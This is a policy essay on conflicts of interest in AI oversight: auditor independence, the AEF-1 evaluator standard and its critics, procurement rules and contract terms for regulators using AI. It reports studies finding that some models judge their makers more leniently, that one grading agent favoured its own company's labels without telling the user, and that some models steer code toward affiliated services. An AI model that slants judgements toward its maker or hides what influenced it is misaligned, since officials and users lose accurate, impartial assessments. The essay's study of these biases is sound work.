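The audit rules are under strain because the largest audit firms now have close ties with AI companies. KPMG committed $2 billion to a partnership with Microsoft in 2023. PwC became OpenAI's first reseller in 2024, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would give about 470,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. A month later, Microsoft, which Deloitte audits, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The investment would matter under Rule 2-01 only if it gave Microsoft significant influence over Anthropic, but it shows how hard it has become to trace these companies' interests in one another.

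In the 1990s, before Sarbanes-Oxley, Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while working with it to sell and install its products. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the firm from taking on new listed audit clients for six months over this arrangement. An AI company that wants to list its shares therefore needs an auditor that doesn't sell the company's products alongside it. It may have few to choose from, because there are only four large audit firms and they have many partnerships with AI companies.

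Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, opened a review of the independence rules in December 2025. In remarks published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, he said that auditor independence was "under increasing pressure in the age of AI", and named private equity investment in audit firms as another risk. Reporters interpreted the review as a plan to relax the rules. Hohl rejected this in June 2026, saying "Nothing could be further from the truth", as Ho (2026) reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. In the same talk, however, he relayed a complaint from a company's directors that the rules left it with no choice of auditor.

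By July the review had three steps. SEC staff would update their published answers to common questions, work with the PCAOB to revise its standards, and then perhaps revisit the SEC's own rules, including provisions that may be "antiquated". A rule proposal would come in 2027 at the earliest, according to *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ). The CAQ represents the audit profession, which would gain from looser rules. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is also considering how technology and private equity affect its own independence rules, according to Cohn's *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (2026).

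People who expect independence rules to loosen can point to the PCAOB's proposal to rescind parts of its 2024 quality-control standards, including a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Rescinding that requirement would remove an outside check, though it isn't an independence rule. Hohl's review hasn't yet produced a proposal to weaken Rule 2-01, so it is too early to call it a loosening. After a year, the review also hasn't answered the most important question here, whether an auditor may rely on AI from a company it audits.

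The latest guidance, from 3 December 2026, doesn't answer it either. SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl's statement on the use of AI in financial reporting is subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). As summarised in 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl says managers remain responsible for their company's accounts and internal controls when they use AI, and can't shift that responsibility to a technology supplier. A regulator could adopt the same principle for its own officials, but they could be fully responsible for a decision and still depend on an interested supplier to make it.

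In November 2026, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, warned firms not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell more services to audit clients, Hodge (2026) reported in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*. Selling non-audit services to audit clients is an old independence problem, and AI gives firms a new product to sell.

### AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators

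The organisations that test frontier models have begun to write their own independence rules, and few laws set such rules for them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, of which 90 rely on self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some allowing either. The stronger requirements for outside checks mostly come from financial supervision and data protection.

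In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Staff of METR, another member, helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, much as American accountants did before 2002. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) had proposed an outside body, closer to the PCAOB, that would vet evaluators and audit their methods.

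*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AEF-1 requires of an evaluation. The evaluator needs enough access to the model, which means at least the ability to send it any question and ideally a view of its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the findings. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

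The AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions in September 2026 for evaluators who work inside AI companies, after several chief executives had called for such arrangements. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the companies or receiving rewards that depend on their findings. It would also protect them from retaliation, including by continuing their funding after an unflattering result.

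A month later, Anthropic adopted similar language in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), stating that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. One of the evaluators it named is the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, the two companies had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well meet Anthropic's criteria. But the partnership, which resembles Ernst & Young's arrangement with PeopleSoft, is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition about other business.

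### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 came from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced the people and money behind the Forum's members. It argued that billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, then examined the standard for gaps.

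*Past and future jobs.* AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. It doesn't cover people who recently left the company or have a job offer from it. According to Bak-Coleman, one METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November 2026 assessment of the company, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". The assessment used staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people at METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so one person could have had considerable influence. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent ties, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. An American auditor in job talks with a client has to tell the audit firm and leave the audit.

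The standard bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar the developer's rivals. The evaluator only has to disclose their shareholdings. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though nothing public shows whether it has any control. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a sensible rule for such conflicts: an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker may discuss a treatment guideline but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an AI regulator could let a rival's model find every mention of a failed test in a developer's filing but not rate how serious the failures are.

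Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister before assessing it, and no specific question on the checklist would catch this. AEF-1 is not obviously laxer here than Rule 2-01, which bans shares held by an auditor's spouse or dependants but generally allows a brother or sister to own up to 5% of the client. Rule 2-01 goes further on jobs, because it also covers siblings who hold accounting positions at the client.

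An evaluator may soften a report because it wants the developer to give it access again. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this problem. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data or model access never had more than partial independence. They also count free credits from a provider as only partial control, since the provider can withdraw them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

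An evaluator that refuses the developer's money may still take money from a donor who owns part of the developer, and AEF-1 doesn't require donors to disclose such stakes. The problem also exists outside the Forum. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between a UN panel on AI and donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

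The Forum doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the December essay, but there are some points in its defence. METR itself published the evidence for the job talks, so it told readers more than the checklist required. METR's internal test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything would have "materially less trust" in the result, which is close to the SEC's general standard. Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators had reasons to be lenient but doesn't identify a finding that anyone softened. METR also disclosed in its November report that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, which did not favour the company.

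But Rule 2-01 doesn't require proof of a softened finding either. The SEC assumed that outsiders can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so it banned the ties themselves. By that standard, Bak-Coleman is right about job talks and recent employment, and both would be easy to fix. A four-year ban on everyone who has worked at an AI company would probably leave too few people able to do the work. The Forum could instead remove anyone in job talks from the evaluation, bar former employees from evaluating their old company's models for a year, and disclose ties from the previous four years.

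Even with these changes, evaluators would lack the auditor's main source of power, which is the ability to refuse to sign. A listed company needs its auditor's signature, so a refusal can cause it serious trouble. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that AI evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's questions can usually find another evaluator or go without one.

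### Paying evaluators from a common pool

Pooled funding would remove the direct link between an evaluator's income and the company it assesses. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, starting with money raised through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them.

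The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

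Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% were. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants themselves cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the pooled payment contributed. Emissions also have a true value that a second person can measure, but judgements about AI risk often don't. Still, this is much stronger evidence than any from the research on audit fees, because the researchers assigned the plants at random.

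A pooled fund for AI evaluations needn't be large. At $200,000 per person per year, salaries for METR's eleven-week assessment would come to about $106,000. If five developers each paid $1 million a year, the fund could cover salaries for more than 40 assessments of that size, not counting computing costs.

Who controls the money matters more. If the Frontier Model Forum chose the evaluators, the companies being evaluated would still be choosing their own evaluators, only jointly. The PCAOB has a better arrangement. Listed companies must pay it a fee set by law, the SEC approves its budget, and no single company can cut that budget. An AI fund could copy this and assign evaluators by lot from an accredited list, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

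A pool would not remove evaluators' fear of losing access, because the developer would still decide who gets to see its models. Evaluators would need a legal right to access, or a contract the developer can't end because of a bad report.

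## Conflict-of-interest rules for buying AI

Audit rules ban certain ties outright because nobody can observe an auditor's thinking. A language model is easier to examine. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing only the company's name, and compare the answers. A regulator deciding how strict to be about its AI suppliers can therefore start with evidence on whether models judge their makers more leniently.

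### Whether models favour their makers

Some AI models favour the company that made them, at least in some tasks. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested this by giving 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. It used 25 kinds of prompt, such as asking whether the story was a reason to boycott the company. Other models graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company. The study adjusted for how bad each story was and how lenient each model was in general.

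Models from four of the seven companies rated their own maker more favourably. As a share of the full range from entirely unfavourable to entirely favourable, the gap was 15% for xAI (about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale), 8% for DeepSeek, 5% for Anthropic and 4% for OpenAI (about 0.14 of a point). Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba did not show this bias.

In one published example, Finke and Casper asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model said no, and added that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over copyrighted data. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek. But an official who read only this answer might well find it reasonable, and the researchers needed thousands of answers to establish that the model leans in DeepSeek's favour.

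Bias can also show up in what a model's answer includes. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user with an interesting job and an offer of a duller, better-paid one asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a well-known paper arguing that people can reshape a dull job. The paper appeared in 15% of answers when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Such an answer can be biased even if every sentence in it is true, and a summary of a safety filing could be biased in the same way by which tests it includes.

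The same researchers had AI agents pick the best of four answers to mathematics questions. One model had written all four, and the researchers attached other models' names at random, so a fair judge would pick each name 25% of the time. Anthropic's agent picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent treated the two names equally on these questions but favoured its own company's label on a set of general questions. Neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced it.

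Betley and colleagues call the company effects small. Claude models leaned towards Anthropic in all four tests of these effects, OpenAI's models leaned towards OpenAI only in the grading test, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed these tests mainly on Claude, so the comparison is probably unfair to it.

The grading bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers. A milder instruction to be fair worked on Anthropic's agent but not on OpenAI's. Removing company names before an AI rates a passage is therefore an easy safeguard, at least where the technical details don't reveal the developer.

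Models may also prefer their own work to a person's. Epoch AI tests models on its staff's tasks, such as planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard in the November round, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This would matter to a regulator that asked its AI to choose between an official's draft and the AI's own, or to assess a filing that the same model had helped write.

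Nobody seems to have tested whether a model favours its maker when it summarises a 600-page safety filing, or whether that would change an official's decision. There is also little evidence on whether models treat particular rivals of their makers harshly. In Finke and Casper's data, the newest models were the least partial at all four companies whose models showed partiality. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at detecting tests.

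The cause of the bias is also unknown. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained its model to protect the company, that the bias might be an accident of training, or that the model might have developed it by itself. A model could therefore be biased even if its supplier honestly promises that it built no bias into it.

### Organisational conflicts in procurement law

Under US procurement law, an organisational conflict of interest exists when a supplier's other business could bias its work for a public body, even if nobody behaves badly. Lawyers usually distinguish three kinds, following a 1995 ruling by GAO, which also decides disputes over federal contracts.

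| Conflict | In an ordinary contract | With an AI supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A contractor sees its competitors' confidential data while working for the government | The supplier can see a rival's safety filing, or the officials' questions about it |
| Impaired objectivity | A contractor evaluates its own products, or a competitor's | The supplier's model rates a filing from the supplier or a rival |
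| Biased ground rules | A contractor helps write the specification for a contract it then bids for | The supplier's model drafts tests that every developer, including the supplier, must pass |

Some evidence suggests that AI could bias the ground rules. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming jobs that needed an outside service several companies could supply, such as file storage. Ten of the models had ties to one of those companies. Six of the ten picked that company's services significantly more often than three unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The gap reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents and built a ten-file program. The researchers studied code, but an official who asks a model to draft the specification for a new case-management system might get a draft with a similar slant.

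Companies can also shape the rules without a contract. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who call large AI companies "co-stewards" of the EU's rules. The companies sign the code of practice that lets them demonstrate compliance, and sit on a task force that supports its implementation. The European Commission says independent experts prepared the code, with input from nearly 1,000 stakeholders. Procurement rules would not cover this influence because it involves no sale.

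Under the long-standing US rule, the official who awards a contract must look for conflicts of interest beforehand and avoid or reduce them, though the agency head can waive the rule. Congress ordered clearer definitions in December 2022, and the government proposed new text in January 2025. Three months later, the president ordered an overhaul of the whole procurement regulation. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies were working from interim text in April 2026, and formal rulemaking was still to come. The detailed rule on conflicts is therefore unsettled while agencies are buying a lot of AI.

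The old text also says that conflicts are most likely in consulting, technical evaluation and similar services, so an agency that buys chatbot licences as ordinary commercial software may never check for them.

### McKinsey, the FDA and the opioid makers

The 2022 law was largely a response to the consulting firm McKinsey's work for both the FDA and opioid makers. That year a House committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both on related topics, some at the same time. The FDA had paid the firm more than $140 million since 2008. For most of that period McKinsey also advised Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin. In 2011, for instance, the FDA hired McKinsey to help reorganise the office that monitors the safety of drugs already on sale.

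The FDA's contracts required McKinsey to disclose conflicts, and the agency relied on the firm to do so. McKinsey did not tell the FDA about its work for Purdue. It later argued that it had advised the FDA on administration, not on particular drugs. The committee documented the overlap in detail, but showing that it changed any FDA decision is much harder. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal investigations into its work for Purdue and the allegation that it had failed to disclose the conflict to the FDA.

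An AI regulator can learn from this case to check for conflicts itself, because a supplier that depends on both sides for business has little reason to volunteer them. It should also be careful about accepting a firewall, which separates the staff who work for one client from those who work for another.

McKinsey could have assigned different consultants to the FDA and to Purdue. That would have protected each client's secrets, but the firm would still have had a reason to keep both happy. In its 1995 ruling, GAO likewise accepted that a firewall can solve unequal access to information but not impaired objectivity. An AI supplier can promise that nobody on its policy team will see the regulator's prompts, but keeping that promise would not resolve the concern about objectivity, because the supplier trained the model that reads the filing.

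### Keeping a firm's model off its own case

The simplest rule is that a regulator never uses a company's model on that company's case. Checking for conflicts when it signs the contract isn't enough. A regulator might buy licences in January from a company that has nothing before it, and receive that company's safety filing in June. It therefore needs to check again whenever a case opens:

1. The regulator's ethics counsel, or someone else outside the case team, lists every AI product the officials would use and finds out which model runs inside each.
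2. The counsel compares those models with a register of suppliers' owners, investments and partnerships. Suppliers must keep their entries up to date, and the regulator checks them against public filings.
3. The counsel decides which models the team may use and for which tasks, and records the reasons. If the usual model is barred, the team switches to the tested spare.
4. The developer can object, much as a party can ask a judge to step aside. To make it harder for the developer to tailor its answers to one model, the regulator can give it a list of approved models and keep its final choice confidential until the decision.

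The hard part is deciding what counts as affiliation. This table gives one possible set of answers:

| Tie to the developer under review | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer made the model, or someone adapted it from one of the developer's models | Barred |
| The model's maker and the developer are linked by a stake of 10% or more | Barred |
| They are linked by a smaller stake | Allowed, with disclosure in the decision |
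| The developer hosts the model on its cloud | Barred on that cloud; allowed elsewhere |
| The model learned from the developer's outputs | Allowed for rating only if its errors overlap little with those of the developer's model |
| The model's maker competes with the developer | Allowed for searching, but not for rating |

The investment threshold greatly affects how many developers the rule excludes. If Anthropic were under review and any investment counted, the rule would exclude Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have all invested in Anthropic or agreed to. It would also exclude OpenAI, because Microsoft held about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025, and xAI, because Nvidia has invested in it. Among the largest American developers, only Meta would remain.

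Accountants generally presume that an investor with a stake of 20% or more has significant influence. Court documents reported in 2025 put Google's stake in Anthropic at 14%, so Gemini could work on Anthropic's case under a 20% threshold but not under a 10% one. Neither threshold captures every financial interest, since a cloud company can earn more from selling services to a developer than from owning its shares. Catal and colleagues faced a similar choice and counted OpenAI as tied to Microsoft because the two companies are partners. When they counted only OpenAI's own services, OpenAI's models still favoured those services in direct code generation.

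Models trained on the developer's outputs are the hardest case. A regulator can ask the supplier for a signed statement, but running its own test for correlated errors is more reliable.

If officials can't use the developer's own model, they will usually use a rival's, and rivals have conflicts of interest too. The long-standing procurement text addressed this by restricting contracts in which a company evaluates a competitor's offers. Officials can avoid most of the problem by running an open-weight model in-house, if it comes from a company that doesn't compete with the developer. If the only good open-weight model comes from a rival, running it in-house at least keeps the filing and the questions away from that rival. A model hosted by a rival is the weakest choice, because even if officials use it only to search for passages, they won't see the ones it misses.

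The rule seems worth adopting. The measured biases are small, but following the rule takes only a day or two of a lawyer's time per case if the regulator has a tested spare model. The regulator also avoids having to prove on appeal that an interested company's model was fair.

### Contract terms that protect an overseer

Keeping a model off one case doesn't protect the regulator on all the others. For those, it depends on what its contract says.

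| Term | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
| No view of queries | The supplier stores no prompts or answers, and its staff cannot read them |
| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' warning before it changes the model, its filters or its hidden instructions |
| Fixed versions | The version used on a case stays available until the time for appeals has passed |
| Audit rights | The regulator or its chosen auditor can inspect access records and try to make the model fail |
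| Portability | The regulator can export its prompts, logs and settings in formats that other products can read |
| Notice before withdrawal | The supplier gives six months' warning before it ends the service, and finishes any open case |

A regulator that reviews AI safety will have particular trouble with the first term. Suppliers commonly keep prompts for some weeks to look for misuse, and their staff may read any that a filter flags. An official reviewing a safety filing has to ask questions about whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and these are likely to be flagged. The contract should therefore exempt the regulator from that monitoring or have someone independent of the supplier do it.

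Suppliers' standard notice periods can be too short for an appeal. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. The officials in the hypothetical case have eight weeks (56 days) for their review, so they could just finish in time, but an appeal court that wanted to rerun the summary would be too late. Suppliers will resist keeping old versions available for years. One compromise is to deposit the weights with a third party that can run them only for a court.

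The main US guidance, OMB's memo M-25-22 of April 2025, covers part of this list. OMB told agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also asked for terms on testing, data portability and transparent pricing, and for notice before a supplier adds new AI features. But a supplier can obey a ban on training and still read the officials' questions, and a duty to announce new features might not cover an unannounced update to an existing model. The memo has no general requirement to keep old versions available.

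In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard AI clause for federal contracts. It would give the government ownership of what it puts into a model and what it gets out, and ban suppliers from using that data for training. It would also make the seller of a service responsible for the developer of the model inside it. That would help agencies that buy through a reseller or get a model inside another product, as Veterans Affairs did with Claude. The draft also attaches political conditions, which raise a separate problem.

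The EU's model clauses, which a network of public buyers updated in March 2025, are stronger on records and audits. They give the buyer technical documentation, automatic logs and a right to audit. Public bodies don't have to use them. The full version is for systems the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as AI that helps judges research the facts and the law, and a lighter version is for other systems. The clauses leave price, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract, so they do little about lock-in.

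Few regulators have the expertise or bargaining power to negotiate all six terms alone. Agencies could learn from one another, but when GAO examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of defence, homeland security and veterans affairs, it found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which terms on data rights or testing had worked. Officials said that their policies didn't require it. OMB had asked agencies to share such lessons through an online repository built by GSA. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons.

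GAO also found that suppliers sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had set no specific requirements for it. In those cases, the agency may have had no say in the terms. A regulator could avoid this by leaving all AI features off, even free ones, until it has a signed contract that includes the regulator's own terms.

### Near-free deals and lock-in

In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business chatbot to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts, and Google's price was 47 cents. These offers let agencies try several products at almost no cost, which helps competition in the first year.

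The $1 deals also seem inconsistent with the rules for individual officials, who generally may not accept more than $50 of gifts a year from a company their agency regulates. If a licence normally costs $60 a month, an agency with 300 users gets a year's software worth $216,000 for $1. GSA negotiated these deals for the whole government, so they are hardly a favour to one regulator. Still, a company with a case before an agency would be supplying that agency almost for free.

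The price tends to rise once staff rely on the product. GSA's October 2026 deal for Claude offered 40% off usage prices, a much smaller discount than the $1 offer. Suppose a regulator switches suppliers after the first year. It spends $15,000 on testing the new model and adapting prompts, as in the earlier example, and gives 300 officials a day of training. If each official costs $200,000 a year and works 230 days, the training day costs about $261,000. The original supplier could therefore charge about $276,000 more than an equally good competitor in the second year before switching would save the regulator money that year.

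Agencies replaced Claude as a chatbot within days in 2026, so a chatbot alone may not create much lock-in. Systems built around a model are harder to replace, and the model may favour its maker's services when it helps build them. In tests by Catal and colleagues, when Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a Google service for the first file of a program, Google's services made up 90% of its choices in later files that did not need them. Some of this is ordinary consistency, but four of the five models that could be compared stuck with their own company's services 30 to 47 percentage points more often than unaffiliated models that had started with the same services.

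A regulator can accept a cheap offer and limit the damage. Before it signs, it should get a written price for the second and third years and judge the offer on the total. People, not the model, should choose which outside services the regulator's software uses. The tested backup also helps, because the supplier knows that the regulator can leave.

### When suppliers become supervised firms

A regulator can also sign a contract with an AI supplier that later comes under its supervision. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial supervisors oversee technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A financial supervisor that drafts its reports with Microsoft's AI is therefore using a product of a company under this oversight.

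OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list but may join it. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in entering the framework. The officials gave no timetable.

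Designation would let supervisors demand information from these developers, inspect them and issue recommendations, with penalties in some circumstances. Supervisors could ask about outages and model changes that a contract might not cover, although the law addresses financial firms' use of the models, not the supervisors' own.

It would also create new conflicts. One criterion for designation is whether suitable alternatives exist. An official who asked Claude how easily banks could replace Claude would be consulting Anthropic's product on whether to supervise Anthropic. European supervisors can prepare by adding two terms to their AI contracts before any designation. The first would bar use of the supplier's model for any work about the supplier, including the decision to designate it. The second would prevent the supplier from gaining any advantage in price or access from the outcome of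 that decision.

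## Independence from the government that supplies the AI

An oversight body can follow every conflict-of-interest rule for AI companies and still get its AI from the government it is supposed to check. Courts, audit offices, inspectors general and legislatures all check the executive branch, but the executive often buys their software, runs their computers or decides which suppliers pass a security review. Using a publicly owned model doesn't solve this problem if its owner is the party under investigation.

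Suppose an inspector general suspects that a department steered contracts to a friend of its minister, and uses AI on the department's platform to search 50,000 emails. The department chooses which models the platform offers and sets conditions on how they behave. Its technicians may be able to see what the investigators ask. The department may also be able to cut off the inspector general's funding or get the inspector general dismissed.

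### Access, logs and money

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, negotiated a $1 offer of Claude for all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). When the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude six months later, the GSA ended the whole agreement, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The order covered only executive agencies, but the GSA, itself an executive agency, also withdrew the offer to Congress and the courts.

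Congress and the courts could still buy Claude at a different price, because GSA had told them to use their own contracts. The House allowed its staff to use Claude in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). This is weak evidence that separate purchasing protected the House, because a judge had already paused the president's order in March.

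Much less is public about who can see usage logs. Before GSA opened its chatbot platform to other agencies, its chief AI officer said that GSA would remain responsible for the platform's infrastructure and analytics (FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*). "Analytics" may mean little more than counts of users, and nothing public shows that GSA reads investigators' prompts. But GSA could learn even from a count that the office investigating it had suddenly become busy. An inspector general who has to use a shared platform should at least hold the logs and the encryption keys.

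In October 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) withheld funds from the council that provides shared services to inspectors general. Oversight.gov, which publishes their reports and hosts many of their websites, went offline. OMB released part of the money weeks later, after Republican senators objected. An AI system funded from the same budget would presumably have gone offline too.

### Political conditions on government AI

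In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under *ideological neutrality*, its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

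*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by OMB's director in December, explains how agencies should enforce the principles. Agencies must write them into new contracts and give staff a way to report answers that break them. Suppliers must hand over their usage policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model. An agency may also ask for the model's hidden instructions, its filters, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. The Department of Energy (2026) had added the guidance to its purchasing policy by May.

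An overseer would want most of those disclosures, and few people would object to truthful answers. But the executive decides what counts as ideological, and the order itself singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. If an auditor asks whether a diversity programme that the administration cancelled had worked, and the model replies that the evidence was fairly good, someone could report that answer as a violation. A supplier with large government contracts would then have a reason to make the model more cautious on the subject, probably for every customer. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened. An audit office could test for it by giving a model the same findings twice, changing only the party in power.

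The guidance applies to both departments and independent regulators. It does not apply to Congress, the courts or GAO, because Vought used a statutory definition of "agency" that covers executive-branch bodies. Vought also exempted an agency's assessment of an AI product whose supplier is the target of enforcement. Agencies don't have to apply the contract terms to free open-source models, but they should check them against the principles before use. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

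GSA's first draft of a standard AI clause would have let the government use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose", the same demand that led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA pulled back from that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for models from American companies. Even a preference is awkward for a regulator of American AI developers, because it favours the companies the regulator reviews.

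### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Under a 1914 law, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

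In the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices sided with the president. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and the majority considered all of this executive power. They overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had protected such commissions.

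The ruling directly concerns only the FTC. But dozens of commissions have similar protections, and the president can now probably remove their members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day on historical grounds. The majority left open whether the ruling applies to some specialised courts. The three dissenters predicted chaos as lower courts work out who else the ruling covers.

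The ruling weakens every other safeguard for a US regulator's AI, because even if the regulator's members sign their own contract with a supplier, the president can replace them. Inspectors general could already be dismissed in practice. In January 2025, the president dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

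The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and suggests that Congress could still require more than a simple majority for some decisions. For instance, a five-member AI commission might need four votes to change its list of approved models. The president's party usually holds three seats. If the law required four votes even when seats were vacant, firing the other two members wouldn't help the president reach four, though no court has tested such a rule. The rule could also keep the commission from removing an unsafe model, so a simple majority should be able to suspend one for, say, 60 days.

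The justices also said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. They distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". That seems to protect GAO, whose head only Congress can remove. It also suggests that a body within the legislative branch could oversee AI by inspecting systems and publishing its findings, while leaving orders and fines to someone else.

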